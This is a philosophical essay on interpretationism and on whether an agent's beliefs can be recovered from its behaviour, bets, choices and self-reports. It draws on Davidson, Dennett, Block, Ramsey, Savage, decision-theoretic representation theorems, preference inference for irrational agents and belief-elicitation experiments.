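An observer who takes the intentional stance can usually ask people what they think and understand the answer. Donald Davidson, the other leading interpretationist, imagined a *radical interpreter* who lacks that advantage and starts out knowing neither what a speaker's words mean nor what he believes. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Davidson* explains the interpreter's problem with an example from W. V. Quine, in which a rabbit runs past and the speaker says "Gavagai!" Davidson assumes the interpreter can tell that the speaker holds this sentence true. But he holds it true partly because of what it means and partly because of what he believes. It may mean "There's a rabbit", or it may mean "There's a cat" and he has mistaken the rabbit for a cat.

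The interpreter therefore has one kind of evidence and two unknowns. According to Jonathan Ellis, in *The Relevance of Radical Interpretation*, Davidson's solution was to hold one unknown steady while solving for the other, a method he took from Frank Ramsey's work on decision theory. The interpreter assumes that the speaker reasons logically and believes what she would believe in his position, unless she finds evidence to the contrary. If he accepts "Gavagai!" when and only when a rabbit is in view, she can conclude that it probably means that there is a rabbit.

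This assumption is known as the *principle of charity*, a slightly misleading name because the interpreter is not being generous. Davidson thinks that a creature with no consistency in its behaviour would have no thoughts to interpret, and that we can identify a disagreement only against a background of massive agreement.

Charity still leaves room for mistakes. In Davidson's 1974 example, a ketch sails by and your companion admires the handsome "yawl". Both boats have two masts, but a yawl's smaller mast stands further back. Your companion may have misjudged the mast's position and formed a false belief. But if his eyesight is good and he has a clear view, he more likely uses the word "yawl" for what you call a ketch, and has made no mistake about the boat. You could learn more by showing him a real yawl and asking what it is. If he calls it a ketch, you can explain both remarks by supposing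 that he swaps the two words, whereas if you suppose that he uses them as you do, you have to ascribe two separate errors to him.

David Lewis set out the problem more formally in an article of the same year. He supposed that we know all the physical facts about a man called Karl and have to work out from them what Karl believes, what he wants and what his sentences mean. Lewis proposed six constraints on a solution:

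- *Charity*: Karl believes and wants what he ought to, given his life history.
- *Rationalisation*: his beliefs and desires give him good reasons for what he does.
- *Truthfulness*: he generally tries to say what is true in his language, and expects others to do so.
- *Generativity*: the meanings of his sentences depend on the meanings of their parts in a reasonably simple way.
- *Manifestation*: his beliefs normally show in what he is disposed to say.
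- *Triangle*: his beliefs are the same whether we express them in his language or in ours.

Under Lewis's principle of charity, we ascribe to Karl the beliefs he ought to have given his evidence, even where we disagree with them. If he has lived among people who misled him, these will include false beliefs. Lewis also preferred to work out Karl's beliefs and desires from his history and conduct before working out what his words mean.

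Radical interpretation, a method for interpreting strangers, may not reveal what belief *is*. Davidson once held that all understanding of other people's speech involves it, which would explain its importance, but he later gave this up. Ellis finds little else in Davidson's work to justify the method. He thinks Davidson assumes from the outset that minds are open to interpretation. Ellis doesn't argue that this assumption is false, but he says that philosophers who think of beliefs as internal entities don't share it.

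Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman, who have applied interpretationism to AI language models, state the view without relying on the details of Dennett's or Davidson's versions. Roughly, an agent has certain beliefs and desires if the hypothesis that it has them explains its behaviour well. To explain it well, the hypothesis should make accurate and easily derived predictions in a wide range of circumstances. The hypothesis about the lectern is accurate and very easy to use, but it covers only one kind of behaviour, staying put.

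### Wrong change at the lemonade stand

Dennett and Davidson both begin by assuming that people are rational, but often people are not. Stephen Stich (2011), in *Dennett on Intentional Systems*, describes buying lemonade from a neighbourhood boy who gives him the wrong change. If we assume the boy is perfectly rational, we have to suppose that he thinks a quarter is worth 23 cents, or that he wants to cheat Stich out of two cents. Stich's first thought is that the boy is not yet very good at sums. That is surely the natural explanation, and it means that the boy knows what a quarter is worth but has drawn a conclusion that doesn't follow, which an ideally rational agent could never do. Stich adds that if belief required ideal rationality, psychologists who study errors in reasoning would be studying something impossible.

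Stich finds two replies in Dennett's work. Sometimes Dennett suggests that when people contradict themselves, there is no coherent way to describe what they believe, and that in extreme cases we give up the intentional stance and fall back on the design stance. This may be right about severe delusions, but we can understand a boy who has got his sums wrong without the design stance. At other times Dennett lets observers correct the ideal of rationality using what they have learnt about human failings, but insists that the ideal remains the basic framework. He had earlier doubted this approach, because he thought building a permissible level of error into a theory of belief was like adding a rule to chess that allows a certain number of illegal moves per game.

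Dennett also suggests that evolution has made us broadly rational. Stich answers that natural selection can favour false beliefs. An animal that once fell ill after eating something may do well to treat all similar food as poisonous, even if most of it is harmless.

Stich himself proposes that we measure other people against ourselves, not against an ideal. He supports this with an example of two factory workers. Oscar, a safety engineer, fails to stop an operation that ends in an explosion. His data logically implied the danger, but nobody could have known this until a mathematician proved a new theorem six months later. Otto's job is to order an evacuation if a red light flashes. He has memorised this instruction, is paying attention and sees the light flash, but he does nothing and says afterwards that ordering an evacuation never occurred to him. Both men have failed to draw a conclusion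 from what they believed. We accept Oscar's excuse at once, but we look for a hidden motive in Otto's case because we cannot imagine making his mistake ourselves.

The boy is a serious problem for anyone who defines belief in terms of perfect rationality, but interpretationists don't need that definition. The best explanation of his behaviour is that he has ordinary beliefs about coins and is bad at subtraction, and Goldstein and Lederman's formulation allows an observer to say so. However, as Stich accepts, if we use ourselves as the standard, we cannot give this kind of explanation for agents whose reasoning is very unlike ours, however regular their behaviour.

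### A machine that looks up every answer

If only the pattern in behaviour matters, it should make no difference what produces it. Stich reports an example in which Dennett imagines two robots, Ruth and Sally, that act just like a woman called Mary. Ruth's internal processes closely resemble Mary's. Sally's program produces the same actions by a quite different method, and her delays and slips may not match Mary's. Dennett holds that Mary's beliefs are equally useful for predicting what all three will do.

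An example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes this view attractive. Rudolfo, an alien, steps out of a spacecraft, settles in the United States and becomes a tax lawyer, a football fan and an activist for the Democratic Party. We know almost nothing about the inside of his head, and he may not even have a brain. It still seems natural to say that he believes a field goal is worth three points.

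Ned Block's *Psychologism and Behaviorism* describes a machine that suggests the answer is no. Its programmers list every possible hour-long typed conversation in which at least one side's contributions are sensible. They may write the replies that Block's Aunt Bertha would give. When someone types a sentence, the machine finds all the conversations on the list that begin with it, picks one at random and prints its second sentence. When the person answers, it finds the conversations that begin with those three sentences, prints the fourth sentence of one of them, and so on. The machine will reply sensibly to anything, but Block says that it has the intelligence of a toaster, because the programmers thought of every reply in advance.

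Block is writing about intelligence, but his machine raises the same problem for belief. Someone who ascribed Aunt Bertha's beliefs to it would predict its replies rather well, but it seems to have no beliefs. Block compares it to a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other, so that his brilliant play is no evidence of how clever he is.

The most obvious objection is that nobody could build the machine. Block considers a rough calculation in which 10^15 meaningful twenty-word sentences yield 10^1500 possible conversations of 100 sentences, far more than the number of particles in the universe. He answers that the machine only has to be logically possible, because he is attacking a claim about what intelligence *is*.

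Dennett's discussion of thermostats suggests a better reply. An ordinary thermostat would work just as well if someone connected it to a water tank, so there is little reason to say that it has beliefs about heat. Suppose we give it an eye that can recognise shivering people, teach it some geography and let it shop around for fuel. Each addition requires more complicated machinery and makes the device harder to use for anything but heating rooms. Judging by behaviour alone therefore excludes most simple mechanisms in practice, even though the definition of belief doesn't mention mechanisms. Block argues that anyone who adds to the definition a requirement that the machine avoid enormous searches has conceded that internal processes matter. Dennett doesn't need that requirement, because he can say that belief consists in rich behaviour and that, in our universe, only certain kinds of machinery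 can produce it.

This seems enough for anyone who wants to know what actual agents believe, since they will never meet Block's machine, though they may well meet a simpler imitation. In the 1960s Joseph Weizenbaum wrote a short program that imitated a psychiatrist by picking out key words and turning the user's remarks into questions. His secretary asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to it in private. Block notes that the program seldom fooled people for long if they set out to test it. A brief conversation is therefore poor evidence that the intentional stance will keep working.

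Block's machine also casts some doubt on what Rudolfo shows. Block agrees that it would be chauvinistic to call Martians unintelligent just because their minds work differently from ours. He claims only that at least one kind of internal process cannot produce intelligence, so Rudolfo could still be intelligent in many different ways. But our confidence about Rudolfo may depend on assuming that something suitable is inside him. If a surgeon opened his head and found a list of prepared answers, many people would probably change their minds about him.

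Even Dennett seems to feel the force of this. Stich quotes him as conceding that discovering some "people" were puppets remotely controlled by Martians would upset our ideas about who has beliefs. But the intentional stance would predict the puppets' behaviour as well as it ever did, so by Dennett's own standard they should count as believers.

### Interpretations that fit equally well

Someone who thinks a belief is like a virus, which a person either has or doesn't have, will object to the claim that neither of two rival interpretations need be the correct one. To them, it looks like a failure of method presented as a discovery. On this view, the father with the whisky bottle either believes that his son has stopped drinking or doesn't, and the observer can't tell which.

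According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Davidson answers that there is no more reason to prefer one of the rival theories than to prefer Fahrenheit to Celsius. Saying that it is 68 degrees Fahrenheit describes the same temperature as saying that it is 20 degrees Celsius. Likewise, Davidson thinks that what is real about meaning is the structure that all the successful interpretations share. The comparison works well when an interpreter can compensate for one change with another, as when she gives "yawl" a different meaning and ascribes a different belief about the boat. It fits the father less well. Everyone agrees about what his words mean, and the two interpretations differ over whether he has one particular belief, so it is hard to see how they could be two ways of describing the same thing.

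Dennett deals with such cases more directly. When people deceive themselves, the intentional stance yields no stable interpretation, and he concludes that there is no fact about exactly what they believe. He says that when and why this happens is still objective, just as it is a fact about a half-melted amplifier that nobody can draw its wiring diagram.

He thinks radically different interpretations of a whole person are possible in theory but negligible in practice. He borrows a comparison with codes from the computer scientist John McCarthy: the longer a coded message is, the less likely two unrelated ways of deciphering it are to both make sense. Lewis was more confident. He wrote that if someone proved that his constraints allowed two perfect solutions that really differed, he would conclude that some constraints were missing.

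The comparison with codes is persuasive for everyday beliefs, because it would be very hard to make sense of a week of someone's life without supposing that she knows where she lives. It is less persuasive when the evidence is only a few choices, and there are proofs that even a complete record of choices can fit more than one combination of beliefs and desires.

### An agent that wants to be misread

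The Muscovite who applauds the purges knows that other people are interpreting him and acts to mislead them. Interpretationists usually reply that people also have reasons for hiding a belief. Someone who ascribes to him disapproval of the purges and a strong wish to stay alive can predict the applause. She can also predict that he might speak differently to an old friend on a walk in the woods, or after crossing the border. A loyal citizen would applaud in Moscow too, but would still defend the purges in Paris. The best interpretation of the Muscovite has to fit what he *would* do in such circumstances as well as what he has done.

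Block recalls a community invented by Hilary Putnam, the "super-super-spartans", who feel pain but have no disposition to show it. A Muscovite could hide his opposition to the purges just as completely, never giving himself away even when drunk, in exile or on his deathbed. For intelligence, Block suggests looking at capacities as well as dispositions. A clever person who pretends to be stupid has no disposition to give clever answers, but would give them if she stopped wanting to hide her ability. Similarly, the Muscovite would condemn the purges if he stopped wanting to seem loyal, while a true supporter would not.

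This gives an interpretationist a way to tell the two men apart, but only by considering how each would behave if his desires were different. If neither man's desires ever change, nothing either man does will show the difference. Presumably something about the Muscovite as he is now, probably in his brain, explains why he would speak out. A representationalist will say that this is the belief. Interpretationists can agree that it explains his behaviour and still say that the belief is the whole pattern of behaviour, including what he would do with other desires. But they are then relying on behaviour that no one will ever observe, and the practical advantage of tying belief to behaviour has largely disappeared.

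On this view, a belief can be hidden from everyone who has ever met the agent, but it must show in how the agent would behave in some possible situation. Ellis reports that for Davidson, an interpreter who knew everything a speaker might do, and in what circumstances, would be in a position to know everything the speaker believes. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) notes that narrow dispositionalists agree with interpretationists that what matters is how an agent is disposed to act. For example, an American who never leaves home may never act on his belief that there is a church in Nice, but he would still say yes if someone asked him, and he would turn down a bet that there is none.

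Under Schwitzgebel's broader dispositionalism, a super-spartan Muscovite who felt disgust at every trial would at least partly believe that the purges were wrong, even if nothing could make him show it.

No real observer knows everything that an agent might do. People who have watched the Muscovite only in Moscow may find that "he supports the purges" has predicted his conduct perfectly for years, but "he is hiding his disapproval" would have predicted the same conduct. Seeing him applaud more in Moscow would not help them decide between the two hypotheses, but hearing one unguarded conversation abroad might. Researchers who test interpretationism on language models likewise see only a sample of what a model would say and do.

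## Can beliefs be worked out from choices?

An observer who knew what an agent would choose from any set of options would have far better evidence than people who have watched the Muscovite only in Moscow. Economists and decision theorists have worked out what the observer could learn about the agent's beliefs from these choices, and which further assumptions the observer would need.

### Revealed preference

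In 1938 the economist Paul Samuelson tried to describe consumers only by what they choose, without using utility, which nobody seemed able to measure. His approach became known as *revealed preference*, because a shopper who takes pears when she could have had apples reveals a preference for pears. Samuelson mainly required that choices be consistent. If she takes pears when apples are available, she should not take apples another time when pears are available. In 1950 Hendrik Houthakker showed that a shopper who meets a somewhat stronger requirement chooses exactly as if she were maximising some utility function. Economists can therefore estimate such a function from her past purchases and use it to predict later ones.

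In *Behaviour and the Concept of Preference*, Sen (1973) objected that choices mean little without assumptions about what lies behind them. *Rationality, Behavioural Economics and Amartya Sen* retells his best-known example, in which a guest leaves the last apple on the table because other people are present. If there had been two apples, she would have taken one. Her choices would break the consistency rule, but she likes apples in both cases and leaves the last one only to be polite.

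In another of Sen's examples, a man's choice depends on what he believes about his host. He accepts an acquaintance's offer of tea, but he would have gone home if offered a choice of tea or cocaine, because that offer would have changed his opinion of the acquaintance. Choices can also mislead when they rest on mistakes. In an example from the philosopher Johanna Thoma, Sam eats a whole spoonful of wasabi because he thinks it is avocado cream. Anyone who concluded that he likes wasabi would make poor predictions about what he will choose to eat.

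We can infer what people want from their choices only if we know what they believe. Chisholm objected that inferring their beliefs from their conduct also requires knowing what they want. The natural remedy is to work out both at once.

### Ramsey's method

Frank Ramsey, a Cambridge philosopher and mathematician, described a way to work out people's beliefs from their choices in "Truth and Probability", written in 1926. He assumed that people choose the option with the highest expected value, which is the average value of its possible outcomes, weighted by how probable the person thinks each one is. Suppose Clara likes concerts best, then films, then walks, then staying at home.

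The first step is to find a proposition that she believes to degree 1/2 and that is *ethically neutral*, meaning that she does not care for its own sake whether it is true. "This coin will land heads" will probably do. Suppose she prefers a concert to an evening at home, and an experimenter offers her two gambles. One gives her the concert on heads and the evening at home on tails, and the other does the reverse. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Frank Ramsey* explains that if she is indifferent between such gambles, her credence in heads must be 1/2. Let h be her credence in heads, and let C and H be the values of the concert and of staying at home. Her indifference means that hC + (1 − h)H = hH + (1 − h)C, which simplifies to (2h − 1)(C − H) = 0. Because she prefers the concert, C − H is not zero, so h must be 1/2.

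The experimenter can now use the coin to measure how much she values other things. Let staying at home be worth 0 and the concert 1. If she is indifferent between a film and either of the two gambles, the film is worth 1/2. If she is indifferent between a walk and a gamble that gives her the film on heads and staying at home on tails, the walk is worth 1/4.

Finally, the experimenter can measure her credence in anything else, such as rain in Lisbon tomorrow. He offers her a concert if it rains there and an evening at home if it doesn't. The concert is worth 1 and staying at home is worth 0, so the expected value of this gamble is her credence in rain. If she likes the gamble exactly as much as the walk, her credence is 1/4.

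This is better than asking how much she would pay for a bet, because a second hundred dollars may be worth less to her than the first. The notion of ethical neutrality has critics, and Elliott's *Ramsey without Ethical Neutrality* develops a version of Ramsey's approach that does not use it.

### Savage's theorem

In 1954 the American statistician L. J. Savage showed how to derive a person's credences and values together from their preferences, without needing a special coin. He described each option as an *act* that assigns a consequence to every possible state of the world. For example, taking an umbrella means you stay dry if it rains and carry it needlessly if it doesn't.

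Savage then set conditions on the person's preferences. She must rank all possible acts in a single order, with no cycles. When she compares two acts, she must ignore any states in which they have the same consequence. If she prefers one prize to another, she must prefer it whatever happens, except in events where she never cares what she gets. If she would rather bet on one event than on another, she must do so whatever the prize.

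Baccelli (2017) explains in *Do bets reveal beliefs?* that if someone's preferences meet all Savage's conditions, there is a probability function and a utility function such that she prefers one act to another exactly when the first has higher expected utility. Savage's method yields only one probability function, and the utility function is unique except for the choice of zero and unit, as with a temperature scale. Philosophers call results of this kind *representation theorems*.

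The probability function is unique only if each prize has the same utility in every state. Savage's conditions do not guarantee this, so an observer may be unable to work out the agent's beliefs from choices alone.

### Two beliefs that fit the same bets

Suppose someone is indifferent between receiving one dollar if it rains tomorrow and receiving one dollar if it does not. If a dollar is worth the same to her in both cases, her credence in rain is 1/2. But if she sells ice cream and is short of money on wet days, a dollar may be worth twice as much to her when it rains. In that case, her credence in rain, p, satisfies 2p = 1 − p, so p = 1/3.

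Offering her more bets would not show which interpretation is right. Suppose a bet pays x dollars if it rains and y dollars if it does not. On the first interpretation, it is worth x/2 + y/2 to her. On the second, it is worth 1/3 × 2x + 2/3 × y, which is two thirds of x + y. Either way, she prefers whichever bet has the larger x + y, so she makes the same choices whether her credence in rain is 1/2 or 1/3. Any other credence between 0 and 1 also fits these choices, given a suitable value for a dollar in the rain. If a dollar is worth k times as much to her when it rains as when it is dry, her credence in rain is 1/(1 + k). That is 1/10 if k is 9, and 9/10 if k is 1/9.

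Economists call this the problem of *state-dependent utility*. Edi Karni often points out how general it is. Given any probabilities and utilities that fit a person's choices, we can pick a positive number for each state, multiply the state's probability by it, and divide the utilities in that state by it. We then rescale the probabilities so that they add up to 1. The rescaling changes every product of probability and utility by the same factor, so the new set fits her choices as well as the old one did.

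Robert Aumann described another case of this problem in a letter to Savage, and Baccelli works it out in detail. Mr Smith's wife needs an operation that will either cure her or kill her. Suppose Mr Smith is a surgeon and thinks the chance of success is 1/2. His wife wants to know his opinion, so she asks a decision theorist to find it out by offering him bets.

If his wife's death would halve the value of money to him, he will bet as though the chance of success were 2/3. If her death would leave him not caring about money at all, he will see no point in betting on her death, and Savage's method will assign it a probability of zero. His preferences meet all of Savage's conditions in both cases, so the decision theorist could not detect the error from them.

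Sometimes an observer can tell from an agent's choices that they may be a misleading guide to his beliefs. Suppose Mr Smith thinks his wife's operation is equally likely to succeed or fail. If she lives, x dollars are worth x to him, but if she dies they are worth only √x, because he would become more cautious. He can bet that the operation fails, or that it succeeds and he also wins a one-in-five draw, a combination he thinks has a probability of 1/10. If the prize is $100, he prefers the second bet, because 1/10 × 100 = 10 and 1/2 × √100 = 5. If the prize is $9, he prefers the first, because 1/2 × √9 = 1.5 and 1/10 × 9 = 0.9. The size of the prize determines which event he seems to think more probable, and this violates one of Savage's conditions.

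Baccelli thinks choices of this kind support only one safe conclusion about belief. If Mr Smith cares what he would receive in some event, he gives that event a probability above zero.

### Attempts to recover a single answer

Savage replied that such cases describe the consequences badly. Mr Smith might receive "$50 and my wife is alive" or "$50 and my wife is dead", rather than just "$50", and it is reasonable to value these differently. But Savage's method requires people to rank every combination of states and consequences, so Mr Smith would have to consider an act that gives him "$50 and my wife is alive" even if the operation has killed her. Baccelli adds that Savage's reply excludes state-dependent utility by definition, although it should be possible to find out whether someone's utility depends on the state. He thinks Ramsey's approach also fails to solve the problem.

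Some decision theorists stop trying to separate probability from utility and work only with their product, which is enough to predict many choices. This may be enough for an insurer, but not for Mrs Smith, who wants to know her chances. It is also a problem for anyone who thinks a belief is whatever best predicts behaviour, because the two interpretations of the ice-cream seller predict the same bets. To choose between them, an interpretationist would need something else, such as the principle of charity, which favours a credence of 1/3 if the seller has just read a forecast that gives a one-in-three chance of rain.

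Karni and David Schmeidler proposed asking about imaginary lotteries. In one, there might be a 70 per cent chance that the operation has succeeded and Mr Smith has $50, and a 30 per cent chance that it has failed and he has $100. He compares this with lotteries that have other prizes and other chances of success. Because each lottery states its own probabilities, his preferences depend only on how much he values money in each case, not on his opinion of the operation. The theorist can then remove this factor from his real bets to find his credence. Karni and Mongin (2000), in *On the Determination of Subjective Probability by Choices*, say that this approach yields a unique answer. The answer may differ from the one a standard theorem gives, even when the person's preferences show no sign of depending on the state.

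This works for most of Baccelli's husbands, but only partly for the one who would stop caring about money. For him, the theorist can establish only that the indifference comes from his values rather than his beliefs. The more serious drawback is that nobody can offer Mr Smith a real choice between different chances of his wife's survival, so he has to say which he would prefer. Baccelli concludes that any complete solution must use preferences that go beyond choices. This is a large concession, because the method's appeal was that it did not rely on what people say.

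Karni (2008), in *A Theory of Bayesian Decision Making*, derives unique probabilities from choices alone by using a wider range of choices. His agents choose both bets and actions that affect how probable the outcomes are, and they can make these choices depend on information they receive. This could help with an archer's beliefs about his own aim, but Mr Smith has no influence on the operation.

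### Do the theorems describe beliefs at all?

All these proposals assume that people's degrees of belief obey the laws of probability and that people maximise expected utility. In 2000 the philosopher Lyle Zynda argued that choices cannot establish even these assumptions. If an agent's choices fit a set of probabilities, we can multiply each one by 9 and add 1. Her degrees of belief then run from 1 to 10, and those for a proposition and its negation add up to 11, so they are not probabilities. But if we also replace the rule of maximising expected utility with one that compensates for the change, the new numbers fit her choices just as well.

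A defender of the theorems can reply, as Davidson did about rival interpretations, that this is only a change of units. That seems fair for ascribing beliefs, since both scales agree about which propositions the agent finds more probable. The two interpretations of the ice-cream seller differ by more than units, because on one she thinks rain and dry weather equally likely, and on the other she thinks dry weather twice as likely as rain. Zynda's argument is a stronger objection to using the theorems to prove that rational credences *must* be probabilities.

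Meacham and Weisberg, in *Rejecting Representationalism*, argue that representation theorems can't be used to explain what degrees of belief are or to justify the rules that decision theorists apply to them. One difficulty is that many people's preferences don't meet the theorems' conditions. In Daniel Ellsberg's 1961 example, an urn holds 30 red balls and 60 others that are black or yellow in unknown proportions. Many people would rather bet on red than on black, but would also rather bet on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow". The first preference suggests that they think red more probable than black and the second suggests the opposite, so no set of probabilities fits both.

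Even when the conditions hold, the theorems don't show that the probabilities constructed from someone's preferences are her degrees of belief, as Easwaran (2014) notes in *Decision Theory without Representation Theorems*. He would rather start with her degrees of belief and work out from them what she ought to prefer. Ramsey himself seems to have given up his psychological reading of these probabilities in a 1929 postscript, *Probability and Partial Belief*, where he treated them as a consistency condition on the theory that we maximise expected utility.

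In 2007, Lina Eriksson and Alan Hájek described a Zen monk who has opinions about the world but no preferences. Because he is indifferent between all bets, his choices are consistent with any credences. Eriksson and Hájek conclude that we should treat degree of belief as a basic concept and stop trying to define it in terms of choice.

Patrick Maher, who defends the theorems, holds that a person has certain credences if they are part of the interpretation that makes the best sense of her preferences. This view allows for people who violate the conditions slightly, and it gives a reason to prefer the familiar rule of expected utility to Zynda's substitute. Someone who holds it might say that the monk has a credence of 0.9 in rain if he would bet heavily on rain once he wanted money. Interpretationists argue the same way about the Muscovite, and the argument has the same drawback here.

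The objections matter much less to those who treat choices only as evidence. Dietrich and List (2012), in *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics*, argue that beliefs and preferences are as real as the electrons that physicists infer from instrument readings. On this view, choices alone might well fail to settle what an agent believes, and economists could use other kinds of evidence too.

Offering someone a bet can also change the belief it is supposed to measure, as Eriksson and Rabinowicz (2013) point out in *The interference problem for the betting interpretation of degrees of belief*. Suppose you are almost certain that nobody will offer you a bet today. If someone then offers you a bet on that, you will no longer be confident of it.

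### When the agent may be irrational

Some AI researchers want machines to learn what people want by watching what they do. These researchers usually assume that people are rational, or rational apart from random slips, though many human errors are systematic. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) ask what an observer could learn about someone without knowing how rational she is.

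They assume that the observer already knows what the person would do in every situation. They model her as two parts. Her *reward function* specifies how much she values each action in each situation. Her *planner* turns this into behaviour, and includes all her skill and biases. The observer sees only the behaviour the two produce together, and has to work out each of them from it.

Any reward function will fit any behaviour if we combine it with a suitable planner. Armstrong and Mindermann describe three particularly simple combinations:

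- The person values nothing, and would behave the same way whatever she valued.
- She values doing exactly what she does, and always chooses the action she values most.
- She values doing anything except what she does, and always chooses the action she values least.

The second treats her like Dennett's lectern, whose supposed desire to stay where it is was chosen to match its behaviour.

These explanations look contrived, but Occam's razor, the principle of preferring simpler hypotheses, does not eliminate them. Armstrong and Mindermann measure a hypothesis's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Every hypothesis that fits the person must yield her behaviour, so its program cannot be much shorter than the shortest program for that behaviour. Each of the three combinations needs only that program and a few more lines, so all three are among the simplest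 hypotheses.

A realistic explanation would probably be longer, because it would have to specify how strong each of her biases is. For example, the last digits of people's social security numbers can affect how much they will pay for things, and this effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. An accurate account of one person would need a great many such details. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that a realistic explanation would be longer, but they do not prove it.

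They can show without that conjecture that simplicity does not distinguish a person's wants from their opposites. Reversing both the correct reward function and the correct planner gives someone who wants the opposite of what the real person wants, and who is exactly as bad at getting it as the real person is good at getting what she wants. This reversed person behaves identically to the real one, and describing her takes only a slightly longer program.

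In one of their examples, Alice is playing poker against Bob and has a full house, kings over tens. She can lose only if Bob holds the other two tens, but he has been playing very confidently. She calls. Perhaps she wants the money and, going by the cards, thinks she will probably win. Or perhaps she is attracted to Bob, wants to flatter him by letting him win, and thinks from his manner that she will probably lose. Her call fits both explanations, even though they give her opposite desires and opposite beliefs.

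We could normally find out what Alice wants by watching what she does when she knows Bob's cards. Armstrong and Mindermann agree, but they think we already rely on many assumptions when we interpret people's behaviour. They also suggest looking at how she reaches her decision. If she estimates her chances from the cards and calls when they are above 1/2, she wants the money. If she estimates them from Bob's behaviour and calls when they are below 1/2, she wants Bob. But this works only if we know which parts of the process represent the cards, Bob's behaviour and her chances.

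People often agree about what others want and where they go wrong. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that we share *normative assumptions* about what people are likely to want and what counts as a reasonable decision, and that we did not learn these from observation alone. One might be that people seldom work hard for the opposite of what they want, and another that they make more mistakes when a problem is difficult. The principle of charity is also such an assumption. Armstrong and Mindermann hope that a few minimal assumptions will be enough and that data can supply the rest. They mention a promising attempt in which a program starts with a model of a person as roughly rational and then adjusts it to fit her systematic errors.

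### Paying for accurate reports

Another way to use choices is to ask people for their credences and pay them according to how accurate their answers are. Economists do this in experiments and political scientists in surveys. The payment rule must reward honesty, and some simple rules don't. Suppose you state a probability q that it will rain, and receive q dollars if it does and 1 − q dollars if it does not. If your credence is 0.6, stating 0.6 will earn you 52 cents on average, but stating 1 will earn you 60 cents on average.

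The squared-error rule avoids this. It pays 1 − (1 − q)² dollars if it rains and 1 − q² dollars if it does not. If your credence is p, the payment you expect is

p[1 − (1 − q)²] + (1 − p)(1 − q²) = 1 − p + 2pq − q² = 1 − p + p² − (q − p)².

Your answer affects only the last term, the loss (q − p)². This loss is zero only when q = p, so your best answer is your actual credence.

This assumes that you want as many dollars as possible on average. Someone who dislikes risk will prefer to make the two payments more equal. Suppose her credence is 0.8 and the utility of x dollars to her is √x. An honest answer would pay her 96 cents or 36 cents. Her best answer is about 0.74, which pays about 93 cents or 46 cents.

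An outside stake also distorts reports that are paid for accuracy. A dollar is worth twice as much to the ice-cream seller when it rains. If her credence in rain is p, her best answer is 2p/(1 + p), so with a credence of 1/3 she should say 1/2. We therefore learn no more about her credence from the paid report than from her bets.

In 2013 Tanjim Hossain and Ryo Okui proposed rewarding people with a chance of winning a fixed prize, using the same formulas to set the probability of winning. Someone who wants the best overall chance of the prize should answer honestly however much she dislikes risk, because she either wins it or does not. The ice-cream seller would still exaggerate the chance of rain, since she would rather win on a wet day.

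This method soon became popular among economists. Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2022), in *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*, tested it in a setting where the correct answer was known. They told students the probability that a red urn had been selected instead of a blue one, then asked them to report it. If the probability was 0.8, a student who said so had a 96 per cent chance of winning the $8 prize if the urn was red and a 36 per cent chance if it was blue, or 84 per cent overall. A student who said 0.7 had chances of 91 and 51 per cent, or 83 per cent overall.

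The researchers told all the students that accurate answers would give them the best chance of winning. The groups, of about 60 students each, differed in what else they learnt about the payments. The table covers the rounds in which the correct answer was not 1/2.

| What students knew about the payments | Wrong answers | Wrong answers that moved towards 1/2 |
|---|---|---|
| The exact chances for each answer | 52.8% | 28.3% |
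| The exact chances, with a calculator to combine them | 39.8% | 16.9% |
| Only that accuracy gave the best chance | 20.3% | 5.8% |

Students who could see exactly how the payments worked were much less accurate. Only 15 per cent of them gave the right answer in every round, compared with half of those who did not see the figures. Another group learnt the figures gradually from feedback, and the share of their answers that were wrong rose from 21.7 per cent in the first two rounds to 34.2 per cent in the last two.

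The students had presumably not forgotten the probability they had just read. Some explained afterwards that an answer of 50 per cent gave them a 75 per cent chance of the prize whichever urn it was. Moving from 80 to 70 per cent, towards that safer answer, lowers the overall chance of winning by only one percentage point. But students who disliked risk more in a separate test were no more likely to give wrong answers. The researchers also showed 162 people the pairs of chances without asking for any belief, and most did not choose the pair with the best overall chance of winning.

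These distortions can change the result of a study. In 2007 Muriel Niederle and Vesterlund found that men were more confident of winning an arithmetic contest than women who performed equally well. Danz and colleagues repeated the study with the new payment. When participants did not see the exact chances, men put their probability of coming first about 15 percentage points higher than women did. When participants saw the chances, the gap was 4 points and not statistically significant. In a later review, *Evaluating Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*, Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2024) conclude that the most popular ways of paying people to report their beliefs discourage truthful answers.

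One option is to tell people only that it is in their interest to answer honestly. This produced the most accurate answers, but Danz and colleagues are uneasy about incentives that work best when people don't understand them. They suggest asking simpler questions, such as which outcome is most likely, and paying for a correct answer. People then have much less to gain from hedging, though an outside stake in the outcome can still make their answers misleading. If the ice-cream seller's credence in rain is 0.4, she thinks it will probably stay dry. But a dollar is worth twice as much to her if it rains, so she does better to answer "rain".

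## How far can people's reports of their beliefs be trusted?

Mrs Smith had a decision theorist offer her husband bets to find out what he thought of her operation, when she could simply have asked him. His answer might have misled her too. He might think her chances are poor and tell her they are good, to spare her the worry, which would be a lie. He might say "you'll be fine" for its effect, because that is what people say at such moments, without expecting her to take it as a surgeon's opinion. Or he might sincerely say that he expects the operation to succeed, and be wrong about what he himself expects. (Perhaps he has stopped making plans for the summer and hasn't noticed.)

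People can be sincerely mistaken about what they believe. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Knowledge* gives an example. Kate trusts her therapist, so she believes him when he tells her that she distrusts her mother, though she actually trusts her mother. Few if any philosophers now think that people are infallible about all their mental states, but philosophers disagree about how people know what they believe and how often they get it wrong.

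### Why we usually take people's word for it

*Knowing Yourself is Something You Do* (Peacocke 2018) describes the *first-person authority* people have about their beliefs. We accept what someone says she believes without asking how she knows, and if her account conflicts with somebody else's, we normally prefer hers.

The philosopher Gareth Evans observed in 1982 that people answer questions about their beliefs by thinking about the world rather than searching their minds. If someone asks whether you think there will be a third world war, you think about armies, alliances and the people in charge of them, just as you would if asked whether there will be one. Philosophers call belief *transparent* because you look through the question about your mind to a question about the world.

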